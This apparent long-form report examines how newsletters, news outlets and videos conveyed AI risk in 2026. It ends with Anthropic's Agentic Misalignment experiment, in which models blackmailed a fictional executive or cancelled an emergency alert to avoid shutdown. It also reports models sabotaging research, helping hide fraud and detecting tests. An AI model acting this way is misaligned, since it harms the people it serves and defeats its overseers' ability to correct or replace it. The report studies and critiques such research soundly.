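| Marcus | AI companies, with help from people who predict doom | Frightening claims attract money and concentrate power | Society at large | A boycott of OpenAI's and Anthropic's consumer products |
| Revkin's headlines | A lack of oversight | Not given | "We" | Learn about the subject |
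| Mowshowitz | AI that nobody can align or monitor | Abilities grow faster than alignment research | Everyone | Cooperation and a slowdown |
| Mink | Companies racing to build AI that improves itself | Self-improvement without a plan for control | Everyone | A coordinated slowdown, perhaps with a temporary ban |

The accounts that end in extinction all skip the steps between AI becoming too capable to control and everyone dying. The newsletters can hardly be blamed for this, because Coxon had not supplied those steps. Forlini complained that Coxon's posts were vague and lacked proof, and quoted the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused Coxon of "fomenting fear". Axios called him a whistleblower in a headline, but he exposed no particular wrongdoing. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that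 the pressure to race would make it do so later.

### Which alignment claims survived

The next table compares a digest, an essayist's newsletter and two news outlets on five points.

| | Mink | Newport | Axios | Forlini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions that there is no plan to align superintelligence | Yes, but as "controlling" it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Makes clear that the danger is not from today's models | Yes | No | Yes | No |
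| Presents self-improvement as the source of danger | Yes | Only in a quotation | Yes | Only in a quotation |
| Mentions a temporary ban or pause | Yes | No | Yes, a global pause | No |
| Explains what alignment means | No | No | No | No |

Hubinger's admission that no plan exists spread widely, and also reached readers of Doyle, a British writer whose newsletter is not mainly about AI. Hubinger had made the admission in the same short post as his 10% estimate, so anyone who quoted the whole post passed on both. He made his point about present models in a follow-up, which was easier to miss.

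The meaning of alignment came through much less clearly. Hubinger had said there was no plan to align superintelligence, but Mink wrote that there was no plan for "controlling" it. A company could control a system with the wrong goals, at least for a while, by keeping it off the internet, whereas an aligned system would have the right goals to begin with. Readers of the digest therefore learned that AI might escape human control, but not why it would try to. A longer article on the digest's website, The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*, did define alignment as the problem of making AI behave as intended.

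The digest also left out one of Coxon's more concrete claims, that models detect when developers are testing them. He told Axios this was "just a daily fact" of the work. Bengio and colleagues had reported the same problem, which makes alignment hard to check.

Some coverage also confused the dates. Coxon was writing about the end of the decade, a little over three or four years away depending on how one counts, while Hubinger's estimate covered ten years. The Rundown AI pointed out the difference, but paddo's summary has Hubinger predicting extinction "this decade". If the danger were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean only 3% or 4% by the end of this decade, though Hubinger did not say how his estimate was spread over time.

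Forlini asked what the public was supposed to do and found no answer in Coxon's posts. But Coxon had suggested that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Forlini's complaint was partly justified, because he did not explain who would impose the ban or how anyone would enforce it.

### Is talk of doom marketing?

Merchant and others have long accused the industry of what he calls "doom marketing", in which a company says its technology could end the world, and investors, customers and governments conclude that the technology must be extremely powerful. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, linked the warnings to Anthropic's plan to go public within months, though it conceded that frightening customers looks like self-sabotage. Axios reports that other critics suspect AI companies of inviting regulation that would protect them from smaller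 rivals.

Coxon anticipated the charge and wrote that the warning was "not a marketing stunt." That denial proves little by itself, because a marketer would say the same. He also wrote that many executives sound calmer in the press than in private, whereas an advertising campaign would need them to sound more alarmed in public.

His finances are better evidence. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have owned any of his shares, and told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. Forlini thinks this protects him from the criticism that he stands to make millions from Anthropic's coming share sale. He still has shares in OpenAI and could benefit if talk of doom raised the value of AI companies in general, but he gave up a good deal of money by leaving Anthropic when he did. Hubinger and Marks still work there and have not given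 up money in this way.

In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, Goedecke answers the theory that such warnings are marketing by noting that AI researchers have written about this danger since the mid-2000s, a decade before OpenAI existed. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of competing AI companies asked the American government to help slow the technology down. Clark, covering their statement in Import AI, counted about 1,337 signatories. He co-founded Anthropic, so he isn't a neutral reporter, but it would be odd for so many people at rival firms to join one company's sales campaign. Anthropic's official response to Coxon was more conventional. According to paddo, the company told CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry".

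Another version of the charge is aimed at a movement instead of the company. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) argues that Coxon belonged to effective altruism before he worked on large models. The movement tries to do the most good with limited resources and has put a lot of money into AI safety. Part of Goertzel's evidence is a scholarship whose amount he calls online gossip, and he accepts that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt. The resignation did involve planning, though someone with a sincere warning would also want an audience. paddo notes that the Wall Street Journal published a story quoting Coxon 18 minutes before he posted. Lambert considers this normal practice and doubts that anyone expected the story to grow so large.

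Marcus says that investors put billions more into AI companies whenever people warn that AI will kill everyone, so even honest warnings make the companies richer. That may be true, but investors also respond to better models, which have arrived at the same time as the warnings. One could test his claim by comparing investment after warnings that came without a new product with investment after new products that came without a warning.

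Internal messages would be the best test of sincerity, because if the fear is marketing, employees should sound less worried among themselves than in public. Axios reporters say dozens of insiders had sounded increasingly frightened in conversations over several months. This supports Coxon, though the insiders knew they were talking to journalists rather than to each other.

Another test of whether a company's fear is sincere is what it will give up. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on slowing the pace of AI, in which he said that slowing did not mean halting training. The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. paddo concluded that Amodei gave up nothing by agreeing. But Anthropic has long argued that useful safety research requires access to the most advanced models, so it might keep building them whether or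 not its fear was sincere.

In December, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #197* on a second essay by Amodei, which set out what AI legislation should include and described steps that Anthropic had taken on its own. Such steps are stronger evidence of sincerity the more the company gives up by taking them. If Anthropic supported a law that stopped its own next training run, or held back a finished model while rivals sold theirs, it would be hard to call that advertising.

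## What 25,000 YouTube and TikTok videos say about AI

Coxon's posts had an enormous audience, but in an exceptional week. *Memes > Doom*, a study in the political economist Andy Hall's newsletter Free Systems, covers roughly 25,000 YouTube and TikTok videos that people could have come across in a more ordinary stretch of 2026. The videos had more than two billion views in total. Nobody appears to have published a similar content analysis of AI newsletters.

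The researchers wanted to compare popular videos with what they call elite discourse, in which AI companies discuss abundance and job losses, safety advocates discuss extinction, and politicians discuss data centres. They found that videos embracing AI outnumber those resisting it by about three to one, and that extinction is a minor subject even in the videos that resist AI.

### How the researchers sorted the videos

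The researchers searched YouTube and TikTok for videos posted in 2026 that matched keywords related to positive or negative feelings about AI. They transcribed the videos with Whisper, then used two language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, to sort the videos from the transcripts in three passes.

The first pass removed irrelevant videos and judged whether each of the others was for or against AI. The second checked those judgements more strictly and gave each a confidence score. The researchers describe this pass as "precision-first", meaning they preferred losing a doubtful video to mislabelling it. In the third pass, the models assigned the remaining videos to topics from a fixed list.

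The researchers checked samples by hand to set the cut-off, the confidence score above which they accepted a video. For example, if they had accepted every video that scored above 0.7 and found many mislabelled, they could have raised the cut-off to 0.8 and checked again. They also watched many of the videos themselves, but they don't report how many labels they checked or how often the models were wrong.

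*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), which also used a language model to classify Whisper transcripts, suggests which errors are likely. The study tested its model on 350 hand-labelled videos. All of the topic errors were irrelevant videos that the model had accepted as relevant. The stance errors were on videos that expressed mixed views, which the human labellers had also agreed on less. A video of a comedian using ChatGPT to write a song about losing work to ChatGPT would also be hard for a person or a model to classify.

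The Free Systems researchers weighted each topic by views. One video with a million views counts as much as a thousand videos with a thousand views each, so the topic shares describe what people watched more than what creators made.

### Jokes, job hunting and stolen art

The researchers call the two sides adopters and resisters. The table's middle column gives the researchers' figures, and the last column converts them into shares of all classified views, assuming adopters have three quarters of the views and resisters one quarter.

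| Topic | Share of its own side's views | Rough share of all views |
|---|---|---|
| **Adopters** | | |
| AI memes and effects | 43% | 32% |
| Careers and productivity | 25% | 19% |
| Creative tools | 15% | 11% |
| Education and learning | 8% | 6% |
| AI companions | 4% | 3% |
| Scientific breakthroughs | 1% | 1% |
| **Resisters** | | |
| Creative theft | 22% | 6% |
| Deepfakes and misinformation | 19% | 5% |
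| Job losses | 13% | 3% |
| General dislike of AI | 13% | 3% |
| Existential risk | 8% | 2% |
| Energy and data centres | 6% | 2% |

If resisting videos get a quarter of all views, existential risk gets 8% of that quarter, or about one view in fifty. But resisting videos' share of views may not be a quarter. The researchers say that adopting videos "outnumber" resisting ones, which sounds like a count of videos, and videos on one side may draw bigger audiences. If the average resisting video had twice as many views as the average adopting one, resisting videos would have 40% of all views and existential risk would have about 3%. If it had half as many, the figures would be 14% and 1%.

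Existential risk remains a small topic whether counted by videos or by views. The main result depends more on which count is used, because a ratio of three to one by number of videos could be as low as three to two by views.

The six resisting topics add up to 81%. The researchers don't say what is in the other 19%, which is as large as the deepfake category. Some of it could be about privacy or the effect of chatbots on mental health, since neither has its own category.

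Much of the adopters' material contains no argument about AI. The largest category is clips such as dancing pandas. The next largest includes videos of someone using AI to look for a job and someone using ChatGPT as a financial adviser to plan a way out of debt. AI companies often promote their technology as a way to speed up science, but very little of the material covers that.

The largest group of resisters sees much the same threat from AI as Maria, the illustrator, does. Its members complain that AI companies take artists' work. They encourage one another to commission human artists, and on TikTok they share hashtags such as #noAI and coordinate requests to take down AI-made content, all of which a viewer can do the same day.

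Many of the deepfake videos are news reports, but individual creators also offer tips, such as a "3-finger test" for exposing a scammer using a fake face on a video call. These videos present the harm as misuse, with criminals as the cause and self-defence as the remedy. If misuse counts as part of AI safety, as it does for Bengio and colleagues, the videos studied contain far more about AI safety than the 8% for existential risk suggests.

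Creators who talk about job losses often describe their own case and blame a named person, such as Mark Zuckerberg, or a group, such as "Silicon Valley tech bros". Especially on TikTok, they worry more about manual and service jobs than about the office jobs that AI companies usually warn about. In the small category of videos about data centres, one popular video tells viewers to delete ChatGPT because polar bears and penguins are dying. Other creators complain about the loss of farmland.

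These differences support the researchers' claim that popular videos are more personal than elite debate. Their comparison is lopsided, though, because they counted the videos but relied on a general impression of what elites discuss. They also describe the results as Americans' experience, although YouTube and TikTok views come from all over the world.

### What people hear about extinction

The most popular videos on existential risk mostly pass on the opinions of a few well-known people. Some are clips of Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate often called the godfather of AI, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about risk, according to Fortune (2026). Others summarise what leading figures in AI have said. Viewers learn that prominent people are frightened, which is a reason to take the danger seriously, but may not learn what those people think would go wrong.

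The title of one Hinton video warns that we have two years "before everything changes". It doesn't say what would cause the change or who would be harmed, so a viewer could think it is about jobs.

A TikTok video about Claude Mythos presents the threat more confusingly. In the title, the creator warns of danger if the model "gets into the wrong hands", which is a fair summary of why Anthropic restricted it. But the creator illustrates this fear of misuse with Ultron, the robot in a Marvel film that decides to exterminate humanity. Viewers who remember the robot will come away afraid of the AI itself, when Anthropic had warned about people misusing it.

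A third kind of video interprets AI in religious terms. One creator tells viewers to watch out for AI because "it can be very demonic". This explanation blames the danger on an evil spirit, which alignment research could not remove. It may still be a sincere attempt to explain why a machine that talks like a person is unsettling.

The researchers collected this data before Coxon resigned in September. Fortune reports that when Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February, his post warning that "the world is in peril" drew roughly a million views in 48 hours, a tiny fraction of what Coxon's later drew. Interest in the subject can evidently change a lot within a year, so a sample from the autumn would probably contain a larger share of videos about extinction.

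### Watching a panda dance

A reader who commented on the study doubted that AI memes should count as positive opinions, arguing that someone can use AI to make a funny video without having a good opinion of AI. The researchers had partly anticipated this objection. They call sentiment "a crude object", say this is why they prefer the word "adopters", and accept that the ratio doesn't show that people feel positive about AI in general.

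The new label fits the person who made the panda video, who has certainly adopted AI, better than it fits the millions who watched it. If the ratio holds by views, leaving out the memes cuts the adopters' lead from 3 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1, which still leaves more job-hunting tips, tutorials and demonstrations than complaints. Many of the resisters are complaining about the memes, so more memes could increase the adopters' share while making more people dislike AI.

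A second commenter objected that "views aren't endorsement". A video with two million views counts as adoption even if its comment section is full of people calling it "AI slop". People also watch videos they hate, or scroll past them after the platform has counted a view. The commenter suspected that the ratio measures what creators have an incentive to produce.

Some evidence for this comes from a test by Kapwing, a company that makes video tools, which Constantin (2026) reports in *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*. Of 10,742 videos that TikTok showed to new accounts, 59% were AI-generated junk, about three times the rate on YouTube Shorts. New users haven't yet shown TikTok what they like, so these videos are little evidence of their tastes. They may reflect other users' tastes, since TikTok presumably starts newcomers on videos that have held other people's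 attention.

*Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* (2025), another study of online videos, supports the idea that people enjoy videos about creative and entertaining uses of AI, which tended to get more views, likes and comments. Likes are better evidence of approval than views, though comments can be negative. The study also found that technical and future-oriented videos appealed to a niche audience, while privacy, job losses and misinformation resonated more widely. Discussion of existential risk is usually technical and about the future, which may help explain its small share.

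Counting views also gives a few seconds of attention the same weight as a long viewing. In 2025, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and makes videos about AI risk, released a documentary called "We're Not Ready for Superintelligence". According to its *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context’s First Two Videos*, the film had 8.9 million views and about 1.4 million hours of watch time, or a little over nine minutes per view. That is nearly forty times the length of a fifteen-second panda clip. If the researchers had weighted videos by watch time, documentaries about extinction would have counted for more relative to memes, but so would long tutorials on using ChatGPT at work.

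### Which videos the search could find

The choice of keywords affects the ratio. The researchers searched for words related to positive and negative feelings about AI, but *Memes > Doom* doesn't list them. A longer or better-chosen set of positive words would have found more adopters. A calm explanation of how alignment works might contain none of the keywords, so the search would have missed it.

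Relying on transcripts creates a related problem, because some videos have no speech. A language model can classify an argument about job losses from the transcript, but for a video of a dancing panda it has only the title and description. The strict second pass could also have removed more criticism than enthusiasm if critics are more often ironic, but nobody has tested this.

The general direction, at least, agrees with research that used other methods. *AI as We Describe It* (2025) compared how news outlets, research press releases, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit discuss language models in health care, and found the most positive tone on YouTube. Health is a narrow subject, and people can easily imagine AI's benefits there. The result also suggests that the platforms differ, but the Free Systems researchers give only combined figures for YouTube and TikTok.

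A rival count is the most direct challenge to the figure for existential risk. It gives channels about the subject 271 million views, about six times the 45 million in the sample for such videos. The 45 million figure fits the published shares quite well, since 2% of the researchers' total of somewhat over two billion views is a little over 40 million. This gives some support to the assumption that the three-to-one ratio roughly holds by views.

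The two counts may both be right. A channel's total normally includes everything it has ever published, while the researchers sampled only videos posted in 2026. The 80,000 Hours documentary and the channel's next film, about a chatbot that called itself MechaHitler, had 11.6 million views together, but both came out in 2025, so the sample excluded them. A channel about extinction may also post videos on other subjects, which would inflate its total.

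The larger number does suggest that the sample is a poor guide to how many times people have ever watched such videos. But using it in place of the smaller one would raise existential risk from 2% to about 12% of views without also counting older videos from the meme channels and job-hunting advisers, as a fair comparison would. Someone could settle the matter by taking the rival list of channels, counting only their 2026 videos about existential risk, and checking how many the keyword search had missed.

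### What Spanish-language creators say AI is

The Free Systems figures show which subjects people watched but reveal very little about how well creators explained them. *YouTube Content Creators and AI Imaginaries* (Padilla, 2026) looks closely at explanations in a much smaller set of videos. In Spain, where nearly 53% of people say they know little or nothing about AI, a video called "What is artificial intelligence?" may be the first explanation someone sees.

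Padilla, a researcher at a business school in Barcelona, started with 60,603 videos that a search for "Artificial Intelligence" returned for 2023 and 2024. Of these, 36,662 were in Spanish, and 514 included the question of what AI is in their titles. Padilla kept the 31 with more than 10,000 views and read their captions for recurring themes.

The creators nearly always explained AI by comparing it to a person, saying that it thinks, learns and decides as a human would. One compared a neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, to a baby that learns through stimuli and rewards. Only a mathematics channel defined AI as a branch of mathematics, and hardly any creators described how the technology works.

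Padilla considers these comparisons misleading, but some are close to expert usage. One creator defined AI as the ability to imitate or perform tasks characteristic of human intelligence, and Padilla's introduction says engineers would define it in almost the same way. Padilla also says that the creators' definitions can't be judged for accuracy, because no definition of AI is universally accepted.

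The comparison is more of a problem when creators discuss danger. Padilla found that six of the 31 videos included the idea of a machine uprising, in which AI seizes nuclear weapons and deliberately wipes out humanity. Some creators link this to a "singularity", which they describe as the moment AI becomes self-aware. In these scenarios, the machines may destroy people because they see humans as inferior or as a problem.

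Alignment researchers' argument doesn't require AI to be self-aware or to feel contempt for people. The assistant that deleted 4,000 emails had no contempt for its owner and didn't need to be self-aware to delete them. A viewer who thinks AI becomes dangerous when it becomes conscious might feel safe for as long as it seems unconscious.

Other alarming statements in the videos are closer to what researchers say. Several creators complained that nobody understands what AI systems learn, or that the systems acquire skills no one taught them. Developers do struggle to explain what happens inside their models. But the creators Padilla quotes go from that difficulty to an AI rebellion without explaining how one would lead to the other.

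Six in 31 is 19%, far above the 2% in the Free Systems data, but the studies counted differently. Padilla counted every video that mentioned the idea, even if a fifteen-minute explainer spent only one minute on an uprising. The Free Systems models sorted each video by its topic, and would probably have put that explainer under another topic. Padilla also chose videos that try to explain AI as a whole, whose makers have more reason to mention extinction than someone showing off a Minecraft trap. With only 31 videos, each one changes the result by about three percentage points. Padilla calls the alarmist stories prevalent, which is a strong word for something found in fewer than a fifth of the videos.

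The Spanish-language creators were optimistic about work. They expected AI to take over repetitive, low-skilled jobs and free people for more creative ones, and they presented image generators as a way for designers to get more done. Artists in the Free Systems sample see image generators as theft. Padilla suggests that the Spanish-language creators are optimistic because they belong to the group that uses AI most. The difference may also reflect when the videos were made, since the Spanish-language ones are one to three years older, and how they were chosen, since artists who object to image generators are unlikely to title a video "What is artificial intelligence?"

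Padilla also blames YouTube, which rewards videos that hold attention, and the creators' habit of copying one another's explanations. One of the paper's examples of a deceptive thumbnail is from "AI says why it will kill us all. Experts agree", a video with 1.6 million views. But Padilla didn't interview any creators or compare videos made under different incentives, so this part of the argument relies on earlier research about the platform.

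### A larger study of YouTube

Tina Law's database of more than 50,000 YouTube videos could fill several of these gaps. It covers 2019 to 2025, so it could show how explanations of AI changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Law is asking what information about AI is available on YouTube, who viewers regard as experts, how those people explain AI and how viewers respond to them.

The method resembles the one in *Memes > Doom*: Law and a research assistant, Ela Wang, are labelling a small sample by hand to help AI models classify the rest. Unlike that study, the project will also use the models to analyse images from the videos, which should help with clips that contain no speech, and it will include viewers' comments. Law will be able to see whether most people commenting on an AI-made video are complaining about slop, though commenters are a small and unusually opinionated part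 of any audience.

Which experts viewers trust matters for existential risk, because so many of the popular videos rely on the authority of a few famous researchers. Viewers might trust Hinton, but they might also trust an AI company executive or someone selling a course on getting rich with ChatGPT. UC Davis reports that some of the explainer videos come from firms such as Google, which can use them to win customers.

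So far, Law has described only first impressions. The videos vary widely and include lessons on machine learning, advice on starting a business with AI, and explanations of AI that are entirely AI-generated.

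## How a laboratory test of blackmail became a video about murder

In October 2025, Drew Spartz posted a video about an Anthropic experiment to his AI safety YouTube channel, Species. By his account it has had 10 million views, more than the 80,000 Hours documentary. Anthropic had published the experiment in June under the title *Agentic Misalignment*, the company's term for AI agents that turn against the organisation they work for. Journalists and newsletter writers covered it before Spartz did, and their versions show what each retelling changed.

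### The experiment

Anthropic's researchers invented a company, Summit Bridge, and put a language model in charge of monitoring its email. In some versions they also gave the model the main goal of serving American interests, according to Willison's blog post *Agentic Misalignment*. The emails revealed that an executive called Kyle Johnson was going to wipe the model at 5 pm and replace it with one that had different goals, and that he was having an affair. Nobody told the model to use the affair against him, but the leading models did in most runs. Claude Opus 4 threatened to send the details to the board and added, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential."

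In a second scenario, Johnson is trapped in a server room with too little oxygen. An automatic alert is about to call emergency services, but the model can cancel it. If the model does so, Johnson dies and the replacement never happens.

The researchers tested 16 models from several developers. The main rates come from 100 runs per model.

| Model | Blackmailed Johnson | Cancelled the alert |
|---|---|---|
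| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 54% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | – | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 22% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | – | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | – | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 12% (adapted test) | – |
| o3 | 9% (adapted test) | – |
| o4-mini | 1% (adapted test) | – |

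The three lowest blackmail rates come from iAfrica, which reports that o3 and o4-mini had misunderstood the original prompts. Their scores aren't strictly comparable with the others, but they show that some models rarely resorted to blackmail.

As a control, the researchers also ran the second scenario without giving the models any reason to let Johnson die, and they excluded from the results any model that still cancelled the alert more than 1% of the time. The high rates in the last column are therefore unlikely to come from models that misunderstood what the alert was for.

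### How much the researchers arranged

Getting a model to blackmail anyone took a lot of work. Aengus Lynch, the lead author, went through hundreds of prompts with Claude, according to his comments reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*. His team kept adding details: the chief executive was unreachable, colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, and the deadline was close. Lynch wrote that each detail helped "funnel models toward seeing harmful actions as their only option". The same prompts then worked unchanged on other companies' models, so a quirk of Claude's training is an unlikely explanation.

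Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that they had forced models into "binary choices between failure and harm", whereas a real workplace usually offers alternatives, and they called the server-room scenario "extremely contrived". They also suspected a "Chekhov's gun" effect, named for the principle that a gun shown on stage should later be fired. A model that reads about an affair and a shutdown in the same few emails may treat the affair as something it is supposed to use. The researchers knew of no similar case outside the laboratory.

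*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on "scheming", in which an AI covertly pursues the wrong goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Those attempts collapsed after the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had been cueing the signs without realising it. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, want AI researchers to use fewer anecdotes, more control conditions and less language that implies models have minds. They take the possibility of existential risk seriously and say this is why the evidence needs to be better. Anthropic ran its test repeatedly and included a control, which addresses part of the criticism, but its prompts could still have cued the models.

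One suspected cue was a line telling the model to consider its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Lynch replied that the blackmail continued without it. The blogger Nostalgebraist had dismissed the project as "deeply, offensively unserious", but rewrote the scenario to make it more realistic and was surprised to find that Claude Opus 4 still often misbehaved to preserve itself. This is some of the best evidence for Anthropic's result, because it came from someone who expected the opposite. However, Nostalgebraist also found that the line about goals seemed to matter.

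Later work also links this behavior to the goals models are given. Fortune (2026) reports that Google DeepMind traced the earlier findings largely to prompts that stressed how important the goal was. *SchemeArena* (2026) found that explicit long-term goals were the main trigger for scheming, though it sometimes occurred without one. This is only partly reassuring, because people use agents to pursue goals. Mowshowitz predicted in 2025 that users would soon give agents such instructions all the time.

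### What later models did

The percentages describe models from 2025. heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test, meaning it never blackmails.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, think Claude 4's safety training did not prepare it to act as an agent with tools, because the training consisted mostly of ordinary conversations. They think the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way stories about AI usually go. Anthropic has blamed the blackmail on internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on survival. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the behaviour they wanted, along with stories about well-behaved AI, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. This shows that stories can change the behaviour, but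 it doesn't prove that fiction about evil robots caused it.

A perfect score on the blackmail test may also be a poor guide to how a model behaves elsewhere. After training on dilemmas similar to the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Kutasov and colleagues got better results by training a model to give thoughtful advice about users' ethical dilemmas, which are much less like the test.

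*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes other problems found in new simulations, where models secretly altered a research project they objected to or helped a user conceal fraud. In the research scenario, one Google model secretly sabotaged the project in 11 of 20 runs, another company's model did so once, and the other ten never did. The researchers were searching for failures, so these rates don't show how often models do this in ordinary use.

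### Press and newsletters

Some of the drama came from Anthropic's own announcement, which Mowshowitz reprinted. It called the work "stress-testing" and the victim "(fictional)", but did not mention the forced choice. It also described "deliberate strategic reasoning" by models fully aware that they were acting unethically. The evidence for this awareness was text the models wrote before acting. Grok, for example, called blackmail "risky and unethical" and then recommended it. Summerfield and colleagues point out that researchers disagree about whether such text reveals how a model reaches its answer.

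Reporters had covered an earlier version of the test in May, when Anthropic described it in its safety report on Claude Opus 4. When the larger study came out in June, Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, quoted both the forced choice and the "extremely contrived" death scenario. Nolan also exaggerated the result by wrongly calling DeepSeek's 79% the lowest rate. FOX 29's *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds* mentioned the deaths in the headline and the "controlled experiments" in the first sentence.

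The Neuron, a daily digest, ran a livelier version, which its sister publication eWeek reprinted. Harvey (2025), in *Anthropic Says All AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail if Need Be*, wrote that the study "reads like a corporate thriller" and that the models had gone from helpful assistants to a "vindictive insider threat". Harvey mentioned that the company was fictional but left out the forced choice. Nothing in the results suggests revenge. In its threat to Johnson, the model offered to stay silent if the shutdown was cancelled.

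Harvey offered a remedy, which is unusual for a digest, advising companies not to give an agent both unmonitored access to sensitive information and the power to take irreversible actions. Willison's post quotes a similar warning from Anthropic.

### "Murder" in the title

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes an event for creators in Berkeley, California, where Spartz spoke about the video. He said it flopped at first and became popular after he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper.

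The detail was less obscure than that suggests. Spartz's source list credits the line about murder to *Newsweek*, and Salib (2025) had written in a July legal commentary that nearly every model was willing to attempt "even murder". The list, *Sources for No, Seriously, an AI Blackmailed a Researcher To Avoid Shutdown*, also seems to preserve the video's earlier title, which was already inaccurate because the victim was an imaginary executive. Social Discovery's *Species* gives the current title as "It Begins: An AI Literally Attempted Murder To Avoid Shutdown", so more than one word changed. YouTube might also have started recommending the video for some other reason, so Spartz's story is weak evidence that the word "murder" attracted the audience.

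Playing in the World Game's *AI's go rogue in the service of self-preservation* (2025) includes a transcript of the video, which allows a comparison with the experiment. Spartz tells viewers that researchers "set up a scenario", and near the end he calls it a "safe and controlled setting". He is also right that nobody told the models to blackmail Johnson. But he then claims that "the prompts were totally neutral", although Lynch had publicly described building them to leave no other option. The first source on Spartz's list, a Fortune (2025) report on the May version, mentions that testers had prompted Claude to consider the long-term consequences of its actions.

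His figures are mostly accurate but selective. He names "Claude Sonnet" among the models that let Johnson die more than 90% of the time, which was true of Sonnet 3.6. He doesn't mention that the newer Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of runs and Sonnet 3.7 in none. He then asks how this could be happening to "every major model", without having told viewers that some models hardly ever did it.

The video also explains far more about alignment than any digest item on Claude Fable 5 did. Spartz describes an algorithm that had to design the fastest possible creature and instead produced a very tall one that fell over. This is an example of reward hacking, he explains, because the algorithm scored well without doing what its makers wanted. He then explains instrumental convergence, which means that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once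 it is off. Viewers who stay to the end learn why an AI might act this way, while people who see only the title get just the claim that an AI tried to kill somebody.

Other creators then reused the video. In Asmongold TV's *AI just tried to kill someone to avoid shutdown*, a streamer plays it and comments as he watches. He wonders whether AI is closer to sentience than people imagine, since every living thing wants to go on existing. Later he jokes that "we got Ultron before we got Jarvis", referring to a hostile AI and a helpful one in the Marvel films.

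| Version | Kept | Lost | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's announcement | A stress test, a fictional victim, a model avoiding shutdown | The forced choice | "Deliberate" wrongdoing |
| Nolan | The fictional setting and the forced choice | The models with low rates | Models protecting "their interests" |
| Harvey | The fictional company, a model avoiding replacement | The forced choice | Vindictiveness and the tone of a thriller |
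| Mowshowitz | The forced choice, a model avoiding replacement | Most of the rates | An argument about what the prompts cued |
| Spartz | The scenario, a model avoiding shutdown | The forced choice, the models that rarely let Johnson die | Murder, "sociopathic" AI, lessons on reward hacking and instrumental convergence |
| Asmongold TV | A model avoiding shutdown | Much of the experimental setting | Sentience and a wish to live |

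Every version of the story includes the model's attempt to avoid replacement, probably because that is the plot. The forced choice is the detail most easily left out, and including it makes the story less frightening.

The loaded adjectives may matter less than the missing facts. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave people neutral articles about AI with or without human-like wording, such as a reference to how models "think". The wording made little difference to their views. Another 97 people read articles about AI's dangers and became less confident in safety testing, though the result on loss of control was inconclusive. The neutral articles contained nothing as strong as "sociopathic", and the study didn't include videos.

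### Can an idea survive without its term?

Jeffrey Ladish spoke at the same event in Berkeley. He left Anthropic in 2022 and later founded Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI can evade human control. He told the creators that ordinary people don't talk about recursive self-improvement or "mesa-optimizers", and that "those words don't mean anything to them".

He is surely right about the second term. A mesa-optimiser is a system that has learned in training to pursue a goal of its own, which may differ from the one its developers were training it for. A familiar comparison is with evolution, which favoured people who had children. It did this partly through a desire for sex, but people then invented contraception. Someone can understand this without hearing the word "mesa-optimiser".

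Asmongold's stream shows the same thing happening by accident. About nine minutes in, he works out that an AI built to carry out some operation would have to keep existing to do it, so it would treat any threat to its existence as bad. He evidently didn't need the term "instrumental convergence" to get there, since Spartz's narration doesn't introduce it until more than 13 minutes later.

But the argument soon changes. In the same explanation, the streamer says that the AI's core principle is to continue existing, and that "every major model wants to continue to exist". This makes survival the AI's goal rather than a means to other goals. Someone who believes this might expect a machine with no wish to live to be harmless, but the original argument applies to any sufficiently capable machine with a goal. Using a technical term can preserve such distinctions, and it gives curious viewers something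 to look up.

Instead of using the jargon, Ladish tells strangers in bars and airports, "I think we might all die." They usually ask what he means, and he can then explain the cause and the mechanism. Someone reading a video title can't ask what it means, so the explanation has to reach people who may never click.

### Whether later incidents vindicate the video

Critics complain that videos like this one present a staged result as though it had happened naturally. Summerfield and colleagues had already objected in July 2025 that the media were reporting such research in "lurid terms". The Inquirer adds that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. Anthropic's experiment could not have provided that support, because it involved only one fictional executive.

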